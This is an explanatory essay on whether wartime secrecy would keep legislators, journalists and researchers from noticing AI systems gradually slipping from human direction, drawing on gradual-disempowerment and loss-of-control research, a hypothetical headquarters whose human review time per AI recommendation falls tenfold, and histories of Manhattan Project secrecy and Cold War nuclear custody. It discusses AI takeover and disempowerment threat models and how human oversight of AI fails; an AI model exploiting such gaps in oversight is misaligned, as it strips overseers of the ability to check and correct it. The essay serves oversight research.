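# Would wartime secrecy stop outsiders from noticing that AI systems were slipping from human direction?

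## What is AI drift, and how could an outsider notice it?

Governments at war classify programs, restrict the press and punish people who talk. Outsiders then know less about what the state is doing, and many accept this, since an enemy can read whatever a newspaper prints. Armed forces have also begun to give parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software, built by defense contractors, that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to carry out an attack. If the people who run such software let it make more and more decisions, wartime secrecy might keep everyone else from finding out.

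AI drift is the gradual passing of decisions from people to AI systems without anyone having decided on the whole change. It weakens human direction. People direct a system when they set its aims, understand enough to judge what it does, and can stop or reverse it. They can lose some of these abilities while keeping others. For example, a general may still choose the objective of a campaign and be able to order the software off, even though nobody on the staff can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

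Engineers use a similar phrase, "model drift", when a machine-learning system loses accuracy because the world has changed since its training data was collected. A spam filter from 2015, for example, would miss most of today's spam. AI drift, by contrast, can happen without any loss of accuracy. It may even happen faster when a system is accurate, because busy people stop checking a tool that is usually right.

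Drift also differs from a sudden takeover, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Sudden takeover is the conventional picture of AI catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the newer gradual scenarios, traces that picture through two decades of writing, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom to recent work by Yoshua Bengio. An outside observer could identify a takeover as an event with a date and probably some witnesses, but drift may involve no such event.

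### How control could go in small steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known statement of the gradual argument. They start from the premise that people steer large institutions both explicitly and implicitly. Explicit controls include voting and consumer choice. Implicit control exists because an economy or a state needs human workers, officials and soldiers to function, so it has to take some account of what they will put up with. They argue that as AI replaces human labor and thought in these institutions, both kinds of control weaken, even if each improvement in the technology is modest and no AI system rebels. People might keep the formal right to decide but find that their decisions have little effect.

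Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a shorter version in *Superintelligence Strategy*, under the heading "Erosion of Control". In their account, AI systems begin by writing emails and doing administrative work, and later run projects, then whole departments and supply chains too complex for any manager to follow. Firms that keep people in charge of each decision lose to firms that don't, and as AI speeds up the work, firms need more AI to keep up. Staff lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Armed forces face stronger pressure, because a force that removed its AI would expect to lose to one that kept it. People lose control through what the paper calls "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". It treats this as a separate danger from a person deliberately releasing a harmful AI system or automated AI research outrunning its safeguards.

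Both accounts are arguments about where incentives lead, and neither measures a loss of control that has already happened. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the process as almost inevitable, which their argument doesn't support, since armies sometimes refuse useful technology or surround it with rules that slow it down. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out another weakness, which is that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. A war could well interrupt that progress, for instance by cutting off the supply of chips.

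But competition may not be the only cause of drift. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on rivalry among many systems, while *The Veto Variable* (2026) models a single AI system with no competitors and a correctly specified aim of human welfare. In that model, the system's best strategy can still leave people with formal authority but no real power. This is a theoretical result about an idealized agent, so it is weak evidence about any real ministry, but it does suggest that ending competition would not solve the whole problem.

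The concern about secrecy requires only a much smaller claim, that people can lose control of something without noticing, using technology that exists. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes that claim plausible by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and exists at different levels, so a cabinet may keep control over whether to fight while an operations room loses control over what it hits that afternoon. It also depends on whose control is meant. People can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because the systems around them have become too fast or too disruptive for their plans to work. The paper concludes that this can happen with AI far short of superintelligence (AI that is much better than people at nearly everything).

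Losing some control for a time is also much less serious than disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it, which excludes dependence and temporary delegation. So a government could reverse drift, at least early on, but only if someone noticed it first.

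### Ten officers and a growing queue

Suppose a headquarters has an AI system that recommends actions, and a rule requires an officer to approve or reject each one. Ten officers work eight-hour shifts each day, for a total of 80 hours. If the system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, the officers have a little under five minutes for each, which is enough time to open the underlying report, look at a map and perhaps call someone.

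A year later the system produces 10,000 recommendations a day. There are still ten officers, so each recommendation now gets at most about 29 seconds, even if the officers take no breaks and attend no meetings. The headquarters would need a hundred officers to restore the old review time.

No rule has changed, and a minister could truthfully tell the legislature that an officer still approves every action. But the officers have lost much of their ability to judge what the system does, and that ability is part of human direction. Chin and colleagues call what is missing "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback). It means that whoever controls a process needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, including the ability to step in often enough and soon enough. Nobody chose this result. One team improved the software, another connected more sensors,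 and a budget office declined to pay for more officers, each for its own reason.

Four figures would show the change: the volume of recommendations, the number of staff who review them, the time they spend on each, and the share they reject. The rejection rate is the hardest to interpret. If it fell from 6 percent to 1 percent, the system may have improved, leaving less to reject, or the officers may have stopped checking. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, cautions that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a loss of power, and that whether it becomes one depends on how it affects the person's grasp of reality and their own judgments. One way to test whether the officers are still checking would be to add known mistakes to the queue and count how many they catch.

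A single figure can also mislead. The officers went from rejecting 6 percent of 1,000 recommendations a day to rejecting 1 percent of 10,000, which raised the daily number of rejections from 60 to 100. A press office could accurately announce that officers now overrule the system more often than ever, even though they reject a smaller share of its recommendations.

The officers can switch the system off, but if the headquarters has planned its operations around 10,000 recommendations a day, it would have to do without most of them, during a war, until people learned to do the work again. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of dependence, and none of the four figures would show it. An outsider would have to ask when the headquarters last ran for a day without the system, and how that day went.

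These are all ordinary management numbers, and someone on staff could probably produce them the same day. But a government at war has good reason to withhold them. An enemy could use the volume of recommendations to work out how many targets the force can handle, and the staffing levels to work out how easily he could overwhelm it. A general assurance that people remain in charge gives him nothing he can use, so the government releases that instead.

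### Three kinds of outsider

Outside scrutiny means examination by people who neither run a program nor answer to those who do. For military AI, these are mainly legislators, journalists and independent researchers. To notice drift and act on it, each needs access to the figures or to people who know them, enough technical understanding to interpret the figures, and freedom to tell others.

Legislators have the best claim to access. In the United States, some members of Congress can receive secret briefings and can withhold money from an agency that refuses to answer. Their technical understanding is weaker. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, asks whether members and their staffs could evaluate technical information about AI even if agencies supplied it. Legislators also generally cannot tell voters what they learn in secret briefings.

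Journalists usually have no direct access and depend on insiders willing to talk. They can be good at noticing when an official statement conflicts with a soldier's account. Whether they can publish depends on the law and, in war, on the censor.

Independent researchers are the most likely to understand that a fall from 288 seconds to 29 matters more than a small gain in accuracy, but they tend to have the least access to the data. A researcher who accepts a security clearance to see it gives up much of their freedom to speak, and may no longer be independent in practice.

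Arms inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because they can identify some weapons by physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz recall a nuclear treaty that covered two missiles that looked identical but banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and trained people on both sides could check the reading against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent test yet. Outsiders can detect some physical traces of AI, such as a large data center, but they can't tell from the building how long an officer looks at a screen.

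### How states keep secrets

Classification is the legal marking of information so that only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. Governments do this routinely and on an enormous scale. Pozen (2010) reports in *Deep Secrecy* that US agencies recorded more than 23 million classification activities in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time. The review times of the invented headquarters would be hidden from outsiders without any special order, because a clerk would mark that spreadsheet like every other one in the building.

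Compartmentalization divides a secret program so that each worker knows only the part the job requires. This limits what a spy or a careless employee can give away, but it could also scatter the evidence of drift. The engineers know the volume, the personnel office knows the staffing, the officers know how hurried they feel, and perhaps nobody puts these facts together.

A special access program is a US classified program with tighter access rules than its classification level requires. Pozen, citing a US government commission's report on secrecy, notes that some are "unacknowledged", meaning that even their existence is classified.

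Censorship is aimed at people who have found something out despite the secrecy. Under voluntary censorship, editors agree to hold back certain subjects at the government's request and face no legal penalty if they publish. Under compulsory censorship, the law lets officials stop publication or punish it. Voluntary censorship also alerts editors that there is something to ask about, because an official who asks them not to mention a subject has to name it, or at least its general area.

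That side effect matters because of a distinction Pozen develops from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains, and deep when they don't know that it exists. People can respond to a shallow secret by demanding the document, suing, or voting against the officials who keep it, but they can do none of this about a deep secret. *what is deep secrecy (2010)*, a post on the blog Unredacted, notes that deep secrets are hard to request under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law under which people request government records, because requesters have no idea they exist.

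Pozen measures a secret's depth on a scale, according to how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. The sorts of people can matter more than the number. His example is a plot by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, everyone who knows has similar training and loyalties. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers also know, some of them will probably object, because their main duty is to enforce the law. In the ten-officer headquarters, one auditor who asks for the rejection rate might do more to reveal drift than fifty additional operators with full access.

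Pozen also points out that how deep a secret is depends on how generally one describes it. Everybody knows that presidents try to defeat terrorists, so at that level of generality no method of doing so is a surprise, yet some methods do surprise people. Similarly, the public may know that the army uses AI while no outsider suspects that review time has fallen by nine-tenths. A government can therefore be open about having the technology and still keep the drift a deep secret.

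Drift does not fit even this scheme perfectly, because Scheppele's secrets have a keeper who conceals them on purpose. In the headquarters, somebody deliberately withholds each figure, but the trend may have no keeper, because nobody has worked it out. An official could then honestly deny the trend under oath.

### Patrols, alarms and two black boxes

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways a legislature can find problems in the agencies it oversees. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect agencies on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for affected people, reporters and insiders to complain, and then respond, so a legislature that relies on this method may seem idle. Waiting takes less effort and often works better than it sounds, because the people an agency harms usually know more about the harm than a committee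 would.

Secrecy makes it harder to raise an alarm. The people most affected by the headquarters are in another country, some of them on the enemy's side, and they cannot tell whether an officer spent five minutes or half a minute on the decision that hit their street. Reporters don't have the figures, and the officers who have them, or could guess them, have sworn not to talk. Even without secrecy, it is hard to raise an alarm about drift because no single step looks like an emergency. An officer who complained in March that the queue was a bit longer than in February would sound like someone who wanted a lighter workload.

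Patrols are better suited to gradual change. A committee that asked for the same four figures every quarter would see them change even if nobody had complained, and Congress does carry out a good deal of oversight without an alarm to prompt it. But the committee has to know that the headquarters exists and that review time is worth asking about. If it asks only whether the agency is following the rules, the answer will be yes. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members and their staff, describes oversight as making sure that laws work as intended and that agencies administer them effectively and economically. By that standard, an office where ten people process ten times the work under an unchanged rule looks like a success.

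Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, calls the combination of state secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that title. The outer box is the national security state, which keeps information from adversaries and therefore from almost everyone else. Courts and legislators depend on the executive branch for information about it and tend to defer. The inner box is AI, whose workings are hard to interpret even with full access. According to Patel's summary of the book, members of Congress may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, what part it played in civilian harm, or whether an intelligence report came from AI tools. They may not even know which incidents to investigate, and they may have little desire to investigate because both parties agree that AI is the key to winning a new cold war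 with China.

Not everyone accepts that the inner box is new. At a 2025 panel on the book, according to Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the highly secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. That's a fair question about any one recommendation, but it has less force against drift. The problem there is the number of recommendations and how much human checking remains, and even a very accurate system could produce the same 29 seconds.

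Deeks's main remedy is a statute that would limit high-risk uses of AI and require the executive to notify Congress of certain decisions, much as it now does for covert action and some cyber operations. Patel, who directs the Brennan Center's liberty and national security program and reviewed the book in Lawfare, objects that these models depend on a discrete set of identifiable actions. A covert operation has a start date and a purpose that an official can write down, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously in the background, and Congress would have to work out which of its many outputs require notice.

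The objection is strongest for drift, because drift involves no decision of the kind a notice describes. A rule could apply to a measured level instead of an action. For example, Congress might require a report whenever average review time fell below one minute. The hypothetical headquarters would cross that line at 4,800 recommendations a day, less than halfway to its eventual load. But someone would have to write the rule beforehand, and would already have to know that the headquarters was keeping count.

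## How was the Manhattan Project kept from Congress and the press?

Between 1942 and 1945 the United States built the atomic bomb without telling the public what it was building, and it told only a few members of Congress. The Army ran the work, which became known as the Manhattan Project, mainly at three sites: the Clinton works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Hanford works near Pasco, Washington, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The project needed land, workers and a great deal of money. Only Congress could supply the money, so officials had to keep requesting it from legislators, nearly all of whom did not know what it was for.

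### Money under other names

The clearest account from the time is by Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War. In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (February 25, 1945), he reminded Secretary Henry Stimson that getting funds from Congress without giving the secret away had been a constant problem.

Congress controls spending through appropriations, each of which permits the government to spend a sum on a stated purpose that can be very broad. Patterson wrote that the project's money had come from two appropriations. One was the budget of the Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction branch. The other, which Patterson supervised, was titled "Expediting Production", and a reader would naturally have taken it for money to speed up the manufacture of munitions.

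The project's costs soon became hard to explain. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led the government's wartime research, recommended in *Present Status and Future Program* (1942) that President Roosevelt include at least $315 million for the project in his estimates to Congress early in 1943. When the War Department asked for new appropriations, Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, testified off the record in closed sessions of the House subcommittee on military appropriations. They told members that a secret project accounted for the large amounts, but not what it was for.

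By early 1944 this was no longer enough, because project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center. Until then, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, had applied compartmentalization to Congress as he did to his own workers, allowing nobody access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". Roosevelt now told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

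Stimson, Bush and Marshall met three House leaders in Speaker Sam Rayburn's office on February 18. Stimson gave the history and the cost, Bush explained the science and the likely power of the weapon, and Marshall described how it could help win the war. The leaders promised their full support and agreed to handle the money in committee so that nobody would reveal its purpose. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, which brought the number of legislators who knew to seven out of 531.

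Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who reconstructed the episode, describes in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* how hard the participants worked to keep it out of the written record. One senator got a phone call an hour before a meeting and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading of expediting production. Edmondson searched the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of what the bill contained. She says she would have overlooked the phrase too.

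Seven members of Congress learned the truth in briefings more than a year before Hiroshima, but the briefings were a weak check on the project. Senator Elmer Thomas later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before his briefing, and Rayburn said he had never heard of Bush. They had promised silence, so they could not consult an adviser. They had also agreed to help get the money approved without their colleagues learning what it was for, which made them partly responsible for keeping the secret and unlikely to challenge it later.

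### An angry congressman

By February 1945 the Army had spent $1.2 billion on the project, and 120,000 people worked at its sites. Patterson told Stimson that members of Congress were hearing about it from constituents. The Army had struggled to recruit enough workers, the project seemed mysterious, and people were telling stories of waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported "a growing restlessness and impatience" among members over the project's size and cost and their inability to learn anything official about it.

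This was fire-alarm oversight, in which complaints from outside prompt legislators to act. The constituents had never heard of the bomb, so they complained about the houses, roads and spending they could see.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, took the stories seriously. He regularly visited military sites to look for waste and, according to Thomas's memoir, paid for the trips himself. A year earlier, Patterson had talked him out of visiting the project.

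Then the Expediting Production fund ran short, so Patterson asked a second House subcommittee, which handled budget deficiencies, for permission to move other War Department money into the fund. In closed session he told the members that the project was extremely secret, that the President had ordered it, that it was most important to winning the war, and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection. But Engel was furious that the War Department would not give him any details.

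On February 24 Patterson and Groves met Engel in the office of John Taber, a New York Republican on the deficiencies subcommittee. Richard Wigglesworth, another member, also attended. Patterson scolded Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. He told the three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He assured them that Bush and other highly qualified people backed it, that the country's most capable industrial companies were doing the work, and that Groves spent all his time on it. Engel replied that, as a member of the Appropriations Committee, he had a duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, and said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

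Whether or not Patterson's statement was strictly true, he offered the congressmen a list of reputable people to trust. He supervised one of the two funds that paid for the project, but if he really did not know what the project was for, he could not have judged whether the money was achieving its purpose.

Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly to the War Department, suggested a compromise: Patterson could show Engel a rough breakdown of the Army's spending on land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Engel indicated that this might be enough, although he still badly wanted to see the Tennessee site. Patterson thought the breakdown would satisfy Engel "for the time being" and recommended it to Stimson, who had to decide by Tuesday night because the House would debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday.

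Engel knew how to ask about spending, but the breakdown could have been accurate to the dollar without including anything about the project's purpose or matters such as safety at Oak Ridge.

Engel wanted more than the table of costs. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he agreed not to object to the funds on the House floor only after Stimson and Taber promised him a visit to some of the project's "outside installations". Stimson and Groves went to Clinton on April 10 to prepare for "future trouble with Congressmen", in the history's words. Roosevelt's death two days later delayed the congressional trip until the new president, Harry Truman, approved it.

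In May, Groves and his district engineer guided five members of the House Appropriations Committee around Clinton for two days: Engel, Taber, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder and the chairman, Clarence Cannon. They went home convinced that the Army had spent the money well. Groves later wrote that they had even asked whether he needed more, though Edmondson warns against taking everything he said at face value. She found no record of what Engel himself thought. A delegation of senators had to wait until Japan had surrendered, and saw Hanford instead.

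Engel got further than almost any other member of Congress because he could threaten to go public, and he could make that threat only because he knew something was being hidden. Pozen sees this as the advantage of a shallow secret. But Engel's leverage got him a tour led by Groves, only three months before the bombs fell on Japan.

### The committee that could inspect everything else

The Truman Committee shows that Congress could oversee a war, despite the treatment of Engel. The Senate created it in March 1941, under Truman's chairmanship, to investigate the national defense program, and it became famous for finding waste and bad work. Its members visited camps, shipyards and factories, questioned contractors in public and published reports during the war. In 1943 it exposed an aircraft-engine plant in Ohio that had been passing defective engines to the Army, and a steel mill that had faked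 quality tests on plate for ships.

The same wartime Congress could catch manufacturers hiding faults in ordinary weapons, because workers knew when an engine had failed a test and could tell an investigator. The investigator could then examine the engine, and officials could not plausibly claim that the existence of aircraft engines was secret.

The committee also decided to visit the Pasco site. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist announced that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Patterson recalled in the War Department memo that the department had refused the visit and that Stimson had corresponded with the committee about it. Edmondson sums up Stimson's message to Truman as a request to trust him. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* also credits Stimson with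 persuading Truman to drop his inquiry.

Truman became vice president in January 1945, but Roosevelt still told him nothing about the project. Stimson told him what it was only when he became president that April. As the Senate's best-known investigator, Truman had accepted an assurance from Stimson that he could not check. The assurance was honest, and Stimson had a very good reason for giving it, but an official hiding a failure would have said much the same thing. A legislature's success in policing ordinary contracts is therefore poor evidence that it could police a program the executive has put off limits.

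### Asking editors not to print it

The Office of Censorship, led by Byron Price, a former executive news editor of the Associated Press, published codes that listed subjects for newspapers and broadcasters to avoid. Compliance was voluntary. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that the office could issue a stern rebuke but could not back it with fines or threats. It often acted after a story had appeared, by trying to stop other papers from picking it up.

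Bush proposed in February 1943 that the codes cover atomic energy. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief hesitated because they feared this might do more harm than good. Price's assistant director, Nathaniel Howard, a former Cleveland newspaper editor, convinced them that they had no other way to keep the press quiet. The Office of Censorship had not heard of the project until March 30, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017).

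On June 28, 1943, Price sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. The codes already included a request that editors print nothing about secret weapons or experiments. The note extended that request to atom smashing, atomic energy and atomic fission, to the military use of cyclotrons and heavy water, and to a list of elements that included uranium. A close reader could have worked out roughly what the Army was interested in, so Price was relying on editors to keep quiet about that as well.

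On the censors' advice, Groves let newspapers near Hanford and Clinton print news of local interest as long as they did not reveal the purpose of the work or connect one site with another. The Army had bought a great deal of land at Hanford and displaced about 1,200 residents, some of whom went to court, and a local paper that ignored all this would have looked odd. Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge at Hanford, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the newspapers had agreed to hold back in return for his promise to alert them when the story broke.

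Project staff also read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines looking for slips, and by September 1944 they had listed 77 violations. In one case, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft system on secret work at Clinton on a weapon that might end the war. The censors got that story withdrawn before it spread far. They also got the Washington Post column about the Truman Committee withdrawn, but only after a Spokane paper and the wire services had picked it up.

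The worst failure came on March 13, 1944, when the Cleveland Press ran a story headlined "Forbidden City" by its columnist John Raper, who had vacationed in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and identified the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He described armed guards at the gate and reported gossip that no mechanic was allowed to finish a piece of work before passing it on, along with stories of tremendous explosions. Local people had told him that Oppenheimer was making chemical weapons, or new explosives, or a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

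Raper's article never mentioned an atomic bomb, but Wellerstein ranks it as the worst leak of the project because it gave any spy the site's location, its scale and the name of a prominent theoretical physicist to look into. The security chief at Los Alamos did not think anyone could have prevented it. Thousands of local construction workers had been to the site, and Raper seemed to have combined their gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*.

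Groves stopped other papers from reprinting the article, and the Office of Censorship stopped Time magazine from running a follow-up about atom smashing on the West Coast. Groves also had Raper investigated and considered having him drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

Voluntary censorship worked mainly by keeping the press from connecting facts that were already public. In peacetime, other reporters would have read Raper's column and gone to New Mexico, and one of them might have asked why so many physicists had left their universities. Under censorship, nobody in the press was free to print what they could add. Such a system would be well suited to hiding AI systems' gradual drift from human direction, because outsiders can only see a gradual change by putting several small facts together.

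Officials also monitored fiction. Army agents questioned the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction* and the writer Cleve Cartmill over a 1944 story about an atomic bomb, although both had relied on public information. In April 1945 the Office of Censorship asked the publishers of the Superman comic strip to drop its references to atomic energy, after the strip showed Superman standing in front of a cyclotron unharmed.

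Price knew that officials could abuse such a system. Time reported during the war that he had complained of a "dangerous psychology of overcensorship" among security officers, the press agents of war plants and other self-appointed censors. The magazine said that in hundreds of cases, people had used military security as a pretext to suppress facts that embarrassed their own organizations. One government corporation, for instance, had held up a Tulsa newspaper's story about coal mining for five months. Price announced that only his office had the President's authority to ask the press to withhold news. This helped editors resist requests from other officials, but not the request about the bomb, which came from Price's own office.

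### Who did find out

The project's secrecy was meant above all to stop Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb, and it did that well. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that investigators found no evidence of Axis espionage against the project. Some of this was luck, since the Germans could have read the Cleveland Press, though if they did, they seem to have made little use of it. German scientists were also much less of a threat than the Allies feared. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an Energy Department history, concludes that they were hardly nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. But American leaders could not be confident of that until 1944, and it was reasonable for them to be very careful before then.

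There was also a case for keeping the secret from Congress in particular. Rayburn told a historian that he once caught one of the seven briefed members talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. The story is Rayburn's own and makes him look good. But if it is true, one of the seven legislators who knew had started to talk, which suggests that a secret shared with all 531 would probably have leaked.

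The Soviet Union, a wartime ally, learned far more than Congress did. By early 1943 employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to local Communists, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. By April 1944 a Soviet agent in Chicago had collected considerable technical information from workers at the laboratory there. The most useful material came from Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, were spies. The project's investigators did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until after the war. The Atomic Heritage Foundation judges that the spies did not delay the American bomb but did contribute to the Soviet one, first tested in 1949.

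In the week when Stimson was deciding whether Engel could see what the Army had spent on roads, Soviet intelligence already had technical details of how the project worked. The War Department's security officers were trying to stop the spies too. They dismissed suspects at Berkeley and Chicago, and after September 1943 they investigated more than 1,500 leaks and cases of loose talk. But a foreign intelligence service needs only one knowledgeable insider who is willing to break the law, whereas Engel and Truman asked through official channels and generally accepted a refusal. Secrecy therefore tends to work best against people who respect it, including most legislators and editors.

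### People were still in charge

The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy at war can hide the purpose of an enormous program from nearly all its legislators for about three years. It is much weaker evidence about AI drift, because the project's leaders kept firm control of it. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a Top Policy Group of Bush, Stimson, Marshall and Vice President Henry Wallace set broad policy. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes how a 1941 reorganization put seven scientists and administrators below them in charge of the work. These men knew what they were trying to build and could tell whether it was going well, and Roosevelt could have ended the project. Even the Franck Report and the Szilard petition of 1945, in which scientists urged restraint, were about what people should decide to do with the bomb, and nobody doubted that people would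 decide.

The project was also more physically visible than a drift away from human direction would need to be. Engel heard about it because the Army had hired 120,000 workers and built towns for them. A headquarters that let its software make more of the decisions would not have to take anyone's land and might not hire anyone, so a congressman looking for waste would have no reason to visit.

The historical record is also easier to repair. Smyth warns that the project's papers often left out the importance of plutonium, and even the bomb itself, for security reasons. Historians could fill such gaps because the participants remembered what they had meant. Groves commissioned a classified history of the project in late 1944, and the contents list in The Black Vault's *Manhattan District History* includes a chapter on its contacts with Congress. Nobody could write such a chapter about a change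 that no one had noticed or decided on.

Engel wanted to know what the War Department was spending the money on. Stimson knew but refused to tell him. A minister responsible for the imaginary headquarters with ten officers could answer the same question fully and honestly in a closed session and still not mention the fall in review time, because nobody had told the minister about it.

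## Did Cold War secrecy hide changes in who controlled nuclear weapons?

By the late 1950s, control over US nuclear weapons was moving from Washington to commanders in the field, and from American guards to allied aircrews. The government kept this secret, and most of Congress and the public knew little about it. This is closer to AI systems slipping from human direction than the Manhattan Project was, because the men who ran that project kept control of the weapon they were hiding. The United States was not fighting a major war in the late 1950s, but officials guarded nuclear secrets almost as strictly as if it were.

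Two of these changes make a good comparison because the Eisenhower administration made both within about three years, under the same law and much the same secrecy. One was a change in custody, or who physically held American weapons in Europe, and a congressional committee discovered it within a year. The other was predelegation, a president's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies, and the government released no documents about it for nearly forty years.

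### A word that was not in the law

Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 to oversee the field, with nine members from each chamber and its own technical staff. In 1954, Congress gave the Defense Department more authority over nuclear weapons. In return, the department had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about all its atomic energy work, including matters it had not yet decided.

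The law also barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. When the administration asked in 1958 for permission to share more with its allies, defense officials promised to keep the nuclear parts of each weapon apart from the aircraft or missile that would carry it. Members of the committee repeated this promise to their colleagues, who passed the bill.

The administration had already begun to use different language. In December 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered NATO warheads "under U.S. custody." *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a top secret report by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), points out that the word "custody" did not appear in the Atomic Energy Act. NATO's military headquarters took "custody" to mean that anyone who wanted a weapon without permission would have to use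 force to get it, but did not specify how much.

That definition allowed a series of looser arrangements, each suited to a faster weapon. Americans normally stored the warheads for slow weapons, such as the Honest John rocket, separately. If an alert required them to attach a warhead, they withheld the arming plug, without which it could not explode, until they received a verified order. Some Nike Hercules antiaircraft missiles had to stand ready with their warheads attached, so the Americans held the arming plugs and motor igniters and controlled the firing console. Even reinserting a plug would have taken too long with the longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles, so an American officer and an allied officer each held a launch key. By 1960 NATO's commander also wanted allied fighter-bombers waiting on runways with American bombs already attached.

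Each arrangement had a sensible military reason, since a Soviet attack might leave only minutes to respond. At every stage, officials could say that the United States still had custody. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the committee, told the House in February 1960 that civilian control was eroding, partly through "a gradual step-by-step surrender" to military pressure. The process he described was very similar to drift, except that control was passing to other people instead of machines.

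### Fifteen bases in eight countries

The Defense Department volunteered little of this. James Ramey, who ran the committee's staff, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the department reported only what it considered significant, and only after it had made a final decision. He noted that the committee had no official word of the two-key arrangement until it asked. The department also did not tell the committee in advance about the NATO commander's decision, in January 1960, to put complete American weapons aboard allied planes and missiles on alert. The procedures took effect that July.

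The committee was suspicious anyway. Early in 1960 it had fought a proposal to put American Genie rockets on British interceptors. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, thought the United States would lose sole custody as soon as anyone loaded a weapon onto an allied plane. Holifield thought it would keep sole custody until the plane took off. Lawyers for the State and Defense Departments disagreed with both. According to the committee's own legal memorandum, the Defense Department had not yet explained how Americans would keep custody of a rocket mounted on a British aircraft.

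The press helped too. The morning after a closed hearing on the subject, a New York paper carried a well-informed account of it. Magazines printed photographs of the two-key system while the Defense Department still classified it as secret. Ramey suspected that officials were leaking selectively to build support for the new arrangements. Whatever their motive, the secret was now shallow in Pozen's sense, and members of the committee knew what to ask about.

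In November and December 1960, Holifield and four colleagues visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to his letter to President Kennedy (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). The acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, went with them. Consultants from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two weapons laboratories, helped write the resulting report. Harold Agnew and John Foster were advising the committee on technical controls for the weapons.

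The group concluded that American custody was "fictional". One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The group also wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host government provided. Holifield later told the incoming NATO commander, General Lyman Lemnitzer, that the United States had for practical purposes turned the weapons over to friendly nations. A transcript of that closed session from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) records his worries about unstable governments, sabotage and espionage.

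Some officials thought the visitors had made up their minds before they left home. An appraisal in the State Department's files from about February 1961 says the members "found what many of them hoped to find". The suspicion was reasonable, because the members had been arguing against the administration's policy for a year. But the appraisal did not show that American control was any tighter than they reported. It also acknowledges that a senior department official, testifying to the committee in 1960, had done as much as he could to blur the difference between actual hostilities and readiness for a surprise attack.

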